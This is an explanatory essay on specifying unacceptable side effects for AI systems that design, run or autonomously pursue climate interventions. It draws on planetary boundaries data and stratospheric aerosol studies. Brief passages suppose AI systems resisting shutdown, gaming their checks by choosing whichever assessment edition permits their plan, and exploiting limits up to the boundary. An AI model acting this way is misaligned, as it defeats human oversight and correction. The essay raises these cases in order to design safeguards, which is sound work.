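# Specifying unacceptable side effects for AI systems that carry out planetary-scale environmental interventions

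## What has to be specified, and why a goal is not enough

A planetary-scale environmental intervention is a deliberate attempt to change the climate or the ocean as a whole, usually to undo part of the damage that carbon dioxide does. Examples include spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere and adding alkaline minerals to the sea. An AI system could design such a project, run it day to day, or start one on its own. In every case, somebody has to tell the system what to achieve and what it must leave intact, and the second instruction is much harder to write. That instruction concerns side effects, which are changes that result from pursuing a goal but that the goal does not mention.

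In *Human Compatible* (2019), as summarized by Aibrary, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a very capable AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The system devises a catalyst that does this perfectly, but the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate. Nobody knows of such a catalyst, but the example does not depend on one. The system works as designed. Its goal covers only the chemistry of seawater, so the lost oxygen does not lower the plan's score, and if the catalyst works faster than the alternatives, the system will rank it as the best plan.

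Real proposals for cooling the planet often start from equally narrow goals. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of climate intervention, reports that people frequently define success for sunlight-reflecting methods as limiting or reversing the rise in global average temperature. Yet the cooling would be uneven, and changing the temperature also changes the water cycle. Two plans could lower the average by the same amount but leave the same farmland with very different amounts of rain. A system that evaluated plans only by the average would rate them equally.

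Russell (2019) argued in the *New York Times* that badly written objectives did little harm for decades because AI was not very smart and mostly stayed in the lab. His example of an algorithm acting on a global scale was a climate control system.

### Rewards, constraints, penalties and impact measures

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts". Robots, companies, nations and thermostats all fit that definition. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and the machine works out how to reach it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions. The objective takes the form of a reward, which is a number that the agent receives after each step. A policy is the rule that links each situation to an action, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

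The usual mathematical frame is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the world got there. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

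$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

For an ocean project, the state might be the acidity, temperature and oxygen content of each region. The action might be the tonnes of mineral that ships release this month, and the reward might be the resulting fall in acidity.

This frame can leave out a harm if, for example, the reward has no term for it, as with Russell's catalyst, or the state has no variable for it. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) attribute side effects mainly to gaps in the agent's model of its environment, which they consider inevitable whether people write the model or a machine learns it. For a planetary intervention, this means a limit on oxygen loss does nothing if the planner's simulator does not track oxygen.

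The discount factor can also let harms through, though less obviously. With a factor of 0.97 a year, a harm that occurs in a hundred years counts about 5% as much as the same harm today, and some ocean projects aim to store carbon for centuries.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the side-effects problem to machine learning in its present form. Its standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase while doing another task. Designers who foresee the accident can attach a negative reward to breaking the vase, but they cannot do this for every possible disruption. The paper suggests that the designer should have asked the robot to do its job within "common-sense constraints", or else with as few side effects as possible. The difference between these two instructions matters a great deal in planetary-scale interventions.

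This example compares two plans for the acidification task, using invented numbers. The catalyst earns 100 points for its effect on seawater but uses up 25% of the oxygen in the air. Spreading crushed rock earns 90 points and uses up no oxygen. The catalyst ranks higher if only the goal is scored.

A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet, no matter how much breaking it would improve the plan's score. For example, "No plan may lower atmospheric oxygen by more than 0.1%" rules out the catalyst before the system compares scores. The plans that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible set, and the system picks the highest-scoring plan from that set.

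A penalty is a number of points that designers subtract from a plan's score for the harm it does. If they subtract $\lambda$ points for each 1% of oxygen lost, the catalyst scores $100 - 25\lambda$ and falls behind crushed rock only when $\lambda$ is greater than 0.4. A weight that looks sensible can still fail later. At $\lambda = 1$ the catalyst scores 75 and loses to crushed rock, but an improved catalyst worth 120 points on the goal would score 95 and win. Penalties therefore suit harms that people would accept for a large enough gain, and suffocation is not such a harm. Constraints have a different weakness, since a strict enough list can rule out every plan.

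Both devices work only if somebody has thought of oxygen. An impact measure is a formula meant to remove the need for that foresight. It scores how much an agent changes the world, or its own future options, without listing harms one by one, so it could register the catalyst as a huge change even if no designer had considered the air. The formula doesn't settle how the score should affect the agent's choices. Amodei and colleagues mentioned using it as a penalty, by giving the agent a preference for low-impact ways of reaching its goal, or as a constraint, by giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact.

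*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives two reasons to expect a general measure of side effects to work. Side effects are similar across very different tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad in most of them. They are also probably harmful on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people want. Neither reason applies neatly to the climate, where an intervention that cools the planet is supposed to have an enormous impact and the status quo is a world that is already warming. A narrower focus on reversibility may apply better, since we can at least ask whether a change to ozone, coral or an ice sheet can be undone. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, puts special weight on effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. One of its environments is based on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a box pushed into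 a corner stays there.

Russell considers it a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective, even one with a longer list of prohibitions, because there is very little chance of writing one completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from evidence. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to resist a person who wants to switch it off, and it generally avoids changing features of the world whose value it does not know.

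This is a serious objection to relying on constraints alone, but constraints are still useful. Russell's examples of evidence about human preferences include commands and permissions, and a written limit on ozone loss would be about as clear as such evidence could be. Everyday behaviour is a poor substitute because very few people have ever done anything that reveals how much stratospheric ozone they would trade for half a degree of cooling.

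### Four interventions and how near they are to use

Some interventions reflect sunlight, and others change the chemistry or biology of the sea. Researchers compare cooling methods by their radiative forcing, the change an outside influence makes to the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. Averaged over the globe, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre, and the Earth absorbs roughly 70% of that. Dimming the incoming sunlight by 1% therefore causes a forcing of about −2.4 watts per square metre.

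**Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI)** would add reflective particles to the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above most clouds. Researchers have little doubt that it would cool the planet. It is modelled on the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put 14 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and lowered global temperatures by around 0.5°C the following year, according to SRM360's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*. The eruption raised aerosol optical depth (AOD), a measure of how much light the particles in a column of air block, by roughly 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% less incoming sunlight. Offsetting 1°C of warming would take about 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide every year, released at a height of around 20 km. Few aircraft can fly that high, so SAI would need a specially designed fleet.

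**Marine cloud brightening** would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. The salt gives water vapour more particles to condense on, so the cloud forms more droplets, each smaller, and reflects more sunlight. Australian researchers began spraying seawater over the Great Barrier Reef in 2020, on a scale far too small to affect the climate.

**Ocean iron fertilisation** would add iron to parts of the sea where plankton lack it, so that they grow, take up carbon and carry some of it downwards. Scientists tried this 13 times between 1993 and 2009, according to Science News Explores' *Stashing more CO2 in the ocean could slow climate change*. The plankton bloomed, but the tests were too small and too brief to show any long-term effect. It is still unclear how much carbon would stay in the ocean. According to the University of Tasmania, a fraction can remain there for hundreds of years,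 but much of it returns to the air as the plankton decompose.

**Ocean alkalinity enhancement** looks the closest of the four to practical use. Alkaline material such as quicklime converts carbon dioxide dissolved in seawater into bicarbonate, making the water less acidic and able to absorb more carbon dioxide from the air. Knowable Magazine's *Stashing CO₂ in the sea* describes a power plant in Halifax, Canada, that is part of a pioneering effort to do this. In another field study, reported by Saving Seafood, scientists pumped about 16,200 gallons (some 61,000 litres) of sodium hydroxide into the ocean, with a red dye to track it.

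Alkalinity enhancement also shows how much depends on the wording of a goal. The University of Chicago's *Ocean Deacidification Project* points out that the more carbon dioxide a given amount of alkaline material removes from the atmosphere, the less it reverses acidification, because the absorbed gas makes the water more acidic again. An AI with the goal of removing carbon would put the material where the treated water could absorb as much gas as possible, while an AI with Russell's goal of reversing acidification would presumably put it where the water exchanges little gas with the air.

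The ocean methods are politically easier to pursue than reflecting sunlight, which is more controversial. Many countries openly count on carbon removal in their net-zero targets, though Lazard notes that its current use is small compared with what the 1.5°C target would require. Governments have proposed two resolutions on reflecting sunlight at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found that the field was becoming more public but was still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

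### Three jobs for an AI

What a specification must contain depends on what the AI is there to do.

An AI that **designs a plan for people to judge** can search far more combinations of release locations and amounts than a research team can. By choosing these, planners could cool the planet more or less evenly, according to SRM360. The limits given to the AI need not be perfect, because people make the final decision, but those people can judge only what the plan reports. A committee reviewing Russell's catalyst would have stopped it if the results had included atmospheric oxygen, and might have approved it otherwise. The specification should therefore require the plan to report as many variables as possible, including those on which nobody has set a limit. It should also require checks in more than one climate model, because a search through thousands of candidates is likely to turn up plans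 that look harmless only because one model leaves out the harm.

An AI that **adjusts a running intervention** resembles the thermostat in Russell's definition. It reads the temperature and changes the dose. People have already decided which actions it can take, so there are many harms it cannot cause, and that restriction may protect the world more than any limit on outcomes. It needs limits on quantities that instruments can measure quickly enough to act on, a cap on how fast it may change the dose, and an instruction for what to do as a limit approaches. An instruction to stop, though natural for most machines, would be dangerous here because particles fall out of the stratosphere within a couple of years. If a large SAI programme ended suddenly, rapid warming would follow, an effect known as termination shock, so the specification has to name a safe way to wind down.

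An AI that **acts on its own towards an environmental goal** also chooses the means. It could build things, buy things or persuade people, so limits on the ozone layer and the sea would cover only part of what it might damage. Russell warns that capable machines may act in advance to make sure they achieve the stated objective, which could include making themselves hard to stop. This system needs everything the designer and the adjuster need, plus some protection against harms that nobody listed and firm limits on its influence over people. Nobody yet knows how to write such a specification with confidence. Climate researchers' methods suit the designer and the adjuster best, while much of the work on impact measures is aimed at the independent agent.

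Specifying unacceptable side effects can start with choosing the variables to protect and setting a limit for each. The planetary boundaries framework of 2009 is an obvious place to start; the Scripps Institution of Oceanography describes it as covering nine processes that help keep the planet stable. The next step is to add limits for the known hazards of each intervention, then look for gaps, such as the oxygen in the air, which is not one of the nine. After that, the work is to turn the limits into constraints, add a general measure of impact, and choose a baseline state of the world for comparison. The last steps are to test the result and settle who has the authority to set the limits.

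## Choosing what to measure: the nine planetary boundaries and their limits

The planetary boundaries framework proposes a limit on how far people should alter each of its nine processes. Johan Rockström, then director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and 28 colleagues introduced it in 2009 in *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity*. They wanted to work out how much disturbance the planet can absorb before it stops being a dependable home for large societies. They did not have AI in mind, but anyone specifying unacceptable side effects for an AI system that alters the planet needs a short list of variables with a numerical limit for each, and this is probably the most developed list of this kind.

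### How the framework works

Each process in the framework has one or two control variables, which are measurable quantities that stand for it, because no instrument can measure something as broad as "climate change". The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is one of the two variables for climate change.

For nearly every control variable, the planetary boundary marks the end of the safe operating space, and a high-risk line lies further out. In the zone of increasing risk between them, the chance of serious damage grows as the variable moves further past its boundary, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025). Beyond the high-risk line, severe and irreversible damage becomes a strong possibility.

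The 2009 article called the middle zone the "zone of uncertainty", and that older name makes it clearer why the boundary sits where it does. The researchers estimated the range in which trouble might begin and put the boundary at the cautious end of it. They did not predict that something would break at exactly that value.

The reference state is the Holocene, the mild and stable period that began about 11,700 years ago, after the last ice age. Farming, cities and writing all arose during this period. It is the only state of the planet that we know can support the world as it is today. That is a good reason to be cautious about leaving it, although it doesn't show that every departure would do harm.

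The processes have stayed much the same since 2009, but their control variables have changed. The first version set numerical limits for seven of the nine processes, and humanity had already crossed three of them: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. In 2015 Will Steffen and colleagues published a revision in *Science* that added regional limits for several processes and replaced a cap on cropland with a minimum for forest. They also named climate change and biosphere integrity as core boundaries, since either could push the Earth into a new state by itself. By their count, humanity had crossed four boundaries.

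Katherine Richardson and colleagues put numbers on all nine boundaries for the first time in *Earth Beyond Six of Nine Planetary Boundaries* (2023). They replaced the freshwater limit, which had capped human water consumption, with a limit on the share of land where river flow or soil moisture has left its normal range. They also began to measure the biosphere partly by human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP), the share of yearly plant growth that people take or prevent.

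The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research now updates the assessment every year. The latest edition, *Planetary Health Check 2026*, came out on 21 September 2026 and finds that humanity is outside seven of the nine boundaries, with pressure still rising on all seven. The readings below come from Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), part of an interactive companion to that report. In these readings, ≤ marks a ceiling and ≥ marks a floor.

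| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2026 value | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million (ppm) | ≤ 350 | 450 | 426 | Increasing risk |
| Climate change | Human-caused radiative forcing, watts per square metre | ≤ 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 | High risk |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species-years | ≤ 10 | 100 | about 100 | High risk |
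| Biosphere integrity | HANPP, share of plant growth | ≤ 10% | 20% | 21% | High risk |
| Land system change | Forest left, share of original cover | ≥ 78% | 54% | 64% | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Share of land with disturbed river flow | ≤ 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Share of land with disturbed soil moisture | ≤ 12.4% | 50% | 22.0% | Increasing risk |
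| Biogeochemical flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | ≤ 62 | 82 | 165 | High risk |
| Biogeochemical flows | Phosphorus applied to cropland, million tonnes a year | ≤ 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 | High risk |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of surface seawater | ≥ 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.85 | Increasing risk |
| Aerosol loading | Difference in AOD between the hemispheres | ≤ 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | Safe |
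| Aerosol loading, regional | AOD over South Asia | ≤ 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 | Increasing risk |
| Ozone depletion | Average ozone overhead, Dobson units | ≥ 277 | 263 | 285.7 | Safe |
| Novel entities | Share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety tests | 0% | none | no figure | High risk |

Comparing these readings with last year's is risky. In the 2025 edition, HANPP stood at 30% and forest cover at 59%, against a forest boundary of 75%. Both readings now look better, yet the institute reports that humanity is further outside all seven boundaries than ever. This is probably because each edition rescales its readings with its own definitions, so a reading can change even if the planet has not. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026), another of the companion's pages, warns of this.

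### Where two of the numbers come from

The 2009 team set the carbon dioxide boundary at 350 ppm because they wanted to keep the great polar ice sheets. Evidence from the distant past suggested that the planet was largely ice-free until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100, and the team chose the bottom of that range.

They also doubted that ordinary climate models captured all the warming to come. Those models gave about 3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. With slow feedbacks included, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, the eventual figure came to about 6°C. If $S$ is the warming per doubling and 280 ppm is the preindustrial concentration, the long-run warming at a concentration $C$ is roughly

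$$\Delta T = S \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{280}\right).$$

At 350 ppm, this gives 1.0°C if $S$ is 3°C and 1.9°C if $S$ is 6°C. The same limit can therefore look safe or dangerous depending on $S$, which scientists know only within a range.

Later research gives some support for setting a cautious limit at the lower figure. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, treat 350 ppm as consistent with 1°C of warming. They judge the likelihood of triggering self-reinforcing changes, such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet, to be moderate above 1°C, high above 1.5°C and very high above 2°C. They are much less confident about where other changes would begin, including the dieback of the Amazon forest.

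The carbon dioxide limit rests on real evidence of thresholds, but that evidence only gives a range, and choosing 350 ppm within it depends on how much risk people will accept. Suppose, as a simplification, that there is a single threshold and it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 350 and 450 ppm. Someone who accepts no chance of crossing it will set the limit at 350, and someone who accepts a 10% chance will set it at 360. At today's 426 ppm, the chance of having already crossed it would be 76%.

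The ocean acidification limit has a firmer threshold behind it and a looser connection to that threshold. Aragonite is a form of calcium carbonate from which corals and many shelled animals build their skeletons and shells. Its saturation state is

$$\Omega = \frac{[\mathrm{Ca}^{2+}]\,[\mathrm{CO}_3^{2-}]}{K_{sp}},$$

where the brackets stand for the concentrations of calcium and carbonate in the water, and $K_{sp}$ is their product when the water holds exactly as much aragonite as it can. Below 1, unprotected aragonite dissolves. Carbon dioxide lowers $\Omega$ because it uses up carbonate.

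The ocean acidification boundary applies to the average aragonite saturation state of the whole ocean surface, which is well above 1, the level below which aragonite shells tend to dissolve. The 2009 team set the boundary at 80% of the preindustrial average, reasoning that this would keep polar surface waters above 1 and leave most coral reefs in tolerable conditions. Nobody has found a threshold for the ocean as a whole at 80%. Shell damage has already begun in some polar and coastal waters, even though the global average is about at the boundary.

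The acidification boundary is set at 80% of a preindustrial average, and the estimate of that average has changed. Richardson's team used 3.44, which puts the boundary at 2.75, and their reading of about 2.8 was on the safe side. The 2025 assessment adopted a better estimate, which Globaïa gives as 3.57, raising the boundary to 2.86. The 2025 reading was 2.84, so the institute announced that humanity had crossed a seventh boundary. That reading would still have been on the safe side of the old boundary. Acidification is getting worse, but the date of the crossing depended on the revised preindustrial estimate.

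### Adding limits on harm to people

Conditions on a stable planet can still harm many people, so Rockström, Gupta and colleagues calculated two limits for each of several domains. The "safe" limit protects the stability of the Earth system, and the "just" limit protects people from significant harm, such as widespread loss of life, livelihoods or food security, forced displacement and chronic disease. They propose using whichever limit is stricter.

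Three criteria of justice guide the second limit. They cover other species and the stability of the system we share with them; past, present and future generations; and today's countries, communities and individuals. A limit that protects people in 2200 may do little for a farmer who is already losing harvests, so meeting the criteria can require a stricter limit than stability alone would.

For climate, the safe limit is 1.5°C of warming, but the just limit is 1.0°C, where the researchers judge that exposure to significant harm turns from moderate to high. The just limit therefore still allows moderate exposure. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C a decade, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). It passed the just limit years ago and, at that rate, would pass the safe limit around 2030.

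The safe limit of 1.5°C also shows how much room there is for judgement. If each doubling of carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming, 1.5°C corresponds to about 396 ppm, which is 46 ppm more than the planetary boundary allows, even though Rockström was the lead author of both papers. The main difference is that the older planetary boundary is set where the likelihood of triggering large changes becomes moderate, while the newer safe limit is set where it becomes high.

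Two features of the paper may be more useful to someone writing a specification than its headline numbers. It states several limits at more than one level of likelihood, so a government could choose which level it accepts instead of inheriting the scientists' choice. It also sets many limits locally. For example, natural or semi-natural vegetation should cover at least 20–25% of each square kilometre, and people should not alter a river's flow by more than 20% in any month or draw more groundwater in a year than is replenished that year.

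Rockström and colleagues call their limits on harm necessary but not sufficient for justice. Justice also requires that everyone have access to enough water, food and energy, but the paper doesn't put numbers on that minimum. A plan could meet every limit in the paper and still leave poor countries without electricity.

### The dispute over thresholds

Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute published the best-known early critique, *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, in 2012. They argued that six of the nine processes have no global threshold of their own: land use, biodiversity loss, nitrogen, fresh water, aerosols and chemical pollution. Draining a river in Spain does nothing to a river in Canada, so a worldwide limit on water use only adds up local problems. They also saw no evidence that people are best off under Holocene conditions. Nitrogen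 fertiliser pollutes water but also feeds a large part of humanity, and they thought a global cap hides that trade-off.

The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm, by contrast, worried in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018) that the framework was too lenient. They mainly objected to the idea that some amount of biodiversity loss is safe. The framework limits extinctions to 10 per million species-years, or ten a year in a world with a million species. The 2009 team took the natural rate in the fossil record, between 0.1 and 1 for sea creatures, and set the limit at about ten times the upper figure, which they called preliminary. Montoya and his co-authors found no evidence of a global tipping point at that rate or any other. They argued that ecosystems deteriorate as they lose species, and that a boundary encourages people to believe that losses short of it do no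 harm.

Rockström, Richardson, Steffen and the ecologist Georgina Mace replied in the same journal that a boundary is not a tipping point. They had never claimed that every process has a global threshold, and the 2009 article had distinguished processes that do from slower ones with no known threshold. Boundaries are deliberately set well short of the danger. Montoya's team asked in the title of their rejoinder why anyone should speak of a planetary boundary if it is not planetary and the boundary is undefined.

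The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Both accept that several of the processes have no known global threshold. Some of the limits also look like round numbers chosen for convenience. Globaïa gives the reference level for ozone as 292 Dobson units, and the boundary and the high-risk line are 5% and 10% below it. The critics are right that no measurement produced those percentages, but that doesn't make the limit useless. A speed limit of 50 km/h prevents deaths even though it has no physical threshold behind it either.

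The objection to global totals is stronger, and the framework's own researchers have moved towards it. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues concede that an emphasis on the global scale "can be inappropriate" for managing the biosphere and fresh water. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (2025) maps HANPP and EcoRisk, a measure of ecological disruption, on a half-degree grid for every year since 1600, and sets local thresholds by comparison with independent indicators of ecosystem health. By this method, 60% of the world's land is outside its local safe zone and 38% is at high risk, according to the Potsdam Institute's *60 percent of the world’s land area is in a precarious state*.

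The newest proposal avoids the argument about thresholds by using statistics. In November 2026, Su, Rockström, Chen and colleagues proposed four limits for the frozen parts of the planet, which may one day become a tenth boundary. According to Globaïa, each limit sits at the edge of the variable's Holocene range, usually the 5th percentile. For example, sea ice should cover at least 19.8 million square kilometres, but in 2024 it covered 16.5 million. The method has the advantage that anyone with the same data can reproduce the limits. But conditions that are unusual for the Holocene are not necessarily dangerous, and some of the Holocene record comes from climate models because no direct measurements exist. The researchers call the limits precautionary and provisional.

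### What changes when a machine uses the numbers

These researchers wrote for people, so applying their numbers to a machine takes some inference. A minister who hears "350 ppm" can understand that 349 is not perfectly safe and that 351 is not a catastrophe. A constraint set at 350 only passes 349 and fails 351, so anything else the system needs to know about the number has to be written down.

This makes Montoya's complaint more serious than it was for human policy. Governments don't usually try to cause all the damage a limit permits, but an optimiser will if there is anything to gain from it. Average ozone is 8.7 Dobson units above its boundary. If thinning the ozone layer makes a plan even slightly cheaper, a planner with no other instruction about ozone will thin it by 3%, to the boundary of 277 Dobson units. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla,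 2026) reports that the layer's recovery has already slowed. A specification that borrows a planetary boundary should therefore also limit, or at least penalise, how far a plan worsens a variable that is still in the safe zone.

Global totals are dangerous for the same reason. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues calculate that if every river stayed just within its local limit, people could alter 7,630 cubic kilometres of flow a year. People actually alter 3,553, less than half that amount, yet alterations already exceed the local limit on a third of the world's land. A planner given only the total would calculate that more than 4,000 cubic kilometres were still available, and could take them from the rivers that are already worst off. Local limits are better to encode for fresh water, forests and wildlife, even though they require more data.

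The dispute over thresholds also affects the choice between constraints and penalties. Where there is evidence of abrupt and irreversible change, as with the ice sheets, a constraint is the right form, and it should be set early because the threshold is uncertain. Where damage grows steadily, as with nitrogen in rivers, a constraint would wrongly imply a sudden jump in harm. A penalty that rises with the damage describes the harm better, perhaps with a constraint at a much higher level of damage. The specification should record which of these cases each number represents and who accepted the risk, so that later engineers don't assume all fourteen numbers are equally well supported.

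The specification should also store the rule used to calculate each boundary. The ocean's aragonite saturation is 0.01 below its boundary, but a revised estimate of the preindustrial level moved that boundary by 0.11. A system that compares a new measurement with an old boundary could misjudge whether the boundary has been crossed, even if both numbers are free of errors. The measurement and the boundary should come from the same edition of the assessment, and people should approve any switch to a new edition, because a system that could choose for itself might pick the one that permits its plan.

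Some of the limits need checking against each other. By the standard formula, carbon dioxide at its limit of 350 ppm causes a radiative forcing of about 1.2 watts per square metre, but the limit for forcing is 1.0. A plan that brought carbon dioxide down to exactly 350 ppm would therefore exceed the forcing limit unless something else was cooling the planet.

Delayed responses also complicate the choice of measure. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Earth's frozen landscapes have been pushed beyond safe planetary limits* (2026) lists land ice among the declines that have already crossed safe levels. But in Globaïa's figures, the ice now on land weighs 27.63 million gigatonnes, which is above the proposed minimum of 27.48 million. The total falls below that minimum only after subtracting the ice that past warming has already committed to melting, which is at least 0.64 million gigatonnes.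 A plan could therefore meet a constraint on today's ice but violate one on the ice that will remain after this committed melting. Anything that responds over centuries needs the second kind of constraint to protect it.

The list can also cover harms that none of its variables measure. Russell's oxygen-consuming catalyst would be a new synthetic chemical, and the limit for novel entities allows no release without adequate safety testing. The protection this gives depends on which tests count as adequate. Tests on fish and plankton might have found nothing wrong, because the danger was that the reaction would remove oxygen from the air.

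## Side effects of reflecting sunlight, and the limits proposed for them

The planetary boundaries apply to the state of the whole planet, whatever has altered it, so a specification for one kind of intervention also needs limits on the harms scientists expect from it. Scientists have studied the expected harms of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) for decades, mostly in computer models because nobody has run such a programme.

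Most studies assume that aircraft would release sulphur dioxide, which turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid. The droplets cause side effects by dimming the sunlight below them, absorbing heat, and giving other chemicals a surface to react on. *World Climate Research Programme lighthouse activity*, a 2025 review by Haywood, Boucher and colleagues, assumes that side effects grow with the amount of cooling. On that assumption, the simplest limit is a cap on the amount of cooling.

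### Ozone loss

Chlorine from old refrigerants and spray cans is still in the stratosphere, mostly in two compounds that do not destroy ozone. These compounds can react with each other on the surface of a particle and release chlorine in a form that does. Lostier, Segev and colleagues (2026), in *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection*, identify this as the main reaction by which polar stratospheric clouds release chlorine. Sulphuric acid droplets also use up nitrogen oxides, which would otherwise help return the chlorine to an inactive form.

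The largest ozone losses occur over Antarctica in spring. Haywood and colleagues report that enough stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) to cool the planet by 0.5°C between 2020 and 2040 could remove about 60 Dobson units (DU) of ozone there, give or take 20. At its worst, around 2000, the ozone hole reduced Antarctic ozone from about 300 DU to less than 150, so a 60 DU loss would be up to two-fifths as large. For the Arctic, two models gave losses of 13 and 22 DU, with error ranges nearly as big as the estimates. In a 2025 assessment for the UN Environment Programme, *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone*, Neale, Hylander and colleagues put the global loss at 1–2% by the 2030s if a strong programme began immediately.

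A later start would destroy less ozone, because atmospheric chlorine is gradually declining under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts ozone-destroying chemicals. The same limit on ozone loss could therefore rule out a programme in 2030 but allow an identical one in 2060.

A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer but also breaks down ozone near the ground, where it is a pollutant. Moch and colleagues had estimated 67,000 fewer deaths a year from breathing ozone and only 950 more from skin cancer. Neale and colleagues redid both calculations and found that a 10% loss of stratospheric ozone would raise skin cancer deaths by 7.2%, or about 8,100 a year, while the cleaner air would save between 2,000 and 10,600 lives. Including the 6,400 extra deaths that Moch's team had expected from fine particles makes the net effect harmful across that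 whole range.

An AI planner that judged ozone loss only by its effect on total deaths would have counted it as a benefit under the first estimate and a harm under the second. A direct limit on ozone loss avoids that problem.

### Heating of the lower stratosphere

Sulphuric acid droplets warm the air around them by absorbing infrared radiation rising from the Earth, and some sunlight. Temperature differences drive winds, so the effects spread. High above the equator, for example, the wind reverses direction in a cycle of about two years. In several models the heating disrupts or stops this cycle, though less so if the aircraft avoid the equator. Haywood and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to how this would affect the surface.

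Neale and colleagues expect the heating to shift the North Atlantic storm tracks towards the pole, leaving the Mediterranean drier and northern Europe wetter. The heating also lets more water vapour into the stratosphere, where it acts as a greenhouse gas. Models often disagree widely about how the winds would respond, so a limit on the heating itself is probably easier to defend than a limit on any one of its consequences.

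### Shifts in tropical rain

The heaviest tropical rain falls in a belt near the equator called the intertropical convergence zone. If an intervention cools one hemisphere more than the other, the belt moves towards the warmer one. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026) estimates from earlier modelling that a difference in forcing of 0.2 watts per square metre would move the belt by about 0.2° of latitude, or 22 km, and change an index of monsoon rainfall by about 0.7%.

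Volcanic eruptions can leave particles unevenly spread between the hemispheres. Pinatubo's plume spread into both, but most of the particles from El Chichón in 1982 stayed in the Northern Hemisphere, and most of those from Agung in 1963 stayed in the Southern Hemisphere. A planner that released all its particles at one convenient site could produce the same imbalance every year.

### Uneven temperature and rainfall

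The best recent evidence on regional effects comes from G6-1.5K-SAI, an experiment in which research teams simulated the same SAI programme in four climate models. *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results. Each simulation assumed moderate greenhouse gas emissions. From 2035 to 2084, the teams added simulated sulphur dioxide at an altitude of about 21 km, half at 30°N and half at 30°S. They adjusted the total each year to hold the global average temperature at its 2020–2039 level, which represents 1.5°C of warming. In the final twenty years of the simulations, SAI was offsetting about 1.4°C of warming.

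All four models kept the average temperature at the teams' target, but regional temperatures differed between them. In the Japanese and British models, most of the tropics and middle latitudes were less than 1°C too cold, while the Arctic stayed several degrees too warm. The American model CESM made most of the northern hemisphere too cold and most of the southern hemisphere too warm. A second American model, E3SM, came closest to restoring the original pattern.

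Rainfall is harder to restore than temperature. Extra carbon dioxide slightly suppresses rain by warming the air aloft, and dimming the sunlight does not remove the carbon dioxide. If SAI cancels all the warming, it therefore reduces rainfall by more than the warming increased it. Averaged over the four models, warming added 0.09 mm of rain a day and SAI took away 0.11 mm. The net loss of 0.02 mm is less than 1% of the global average of about 3 mm a day.

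The side effects were worse in an older experiment, G6sulfur. For the same 1.4°C of cooling, SAI reduced precipitation by 0.14 mm a day, although warming had added only 0.05 mm, and parts of South America, central Africa and Malaysia became drier. G6sulfur placed its particles near the equator, which probably explains part of the difference. It also offset warming from much higher emissions, so Lee and colleagues warn against crediting the newer experiment's better results to its injection sites alone.

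A small drop in global rainfall can include large local drops. Neale and colleagues cite reductions of up to 10% in June–August rainfall in Amazonia and Patagonia under strong stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). In the G6-1.5K-SAI simulations, the largest changes in rainfall were near the equator, where SAI undid some effects of warming, worsened others and added new ones. The pattern differed among the four models.

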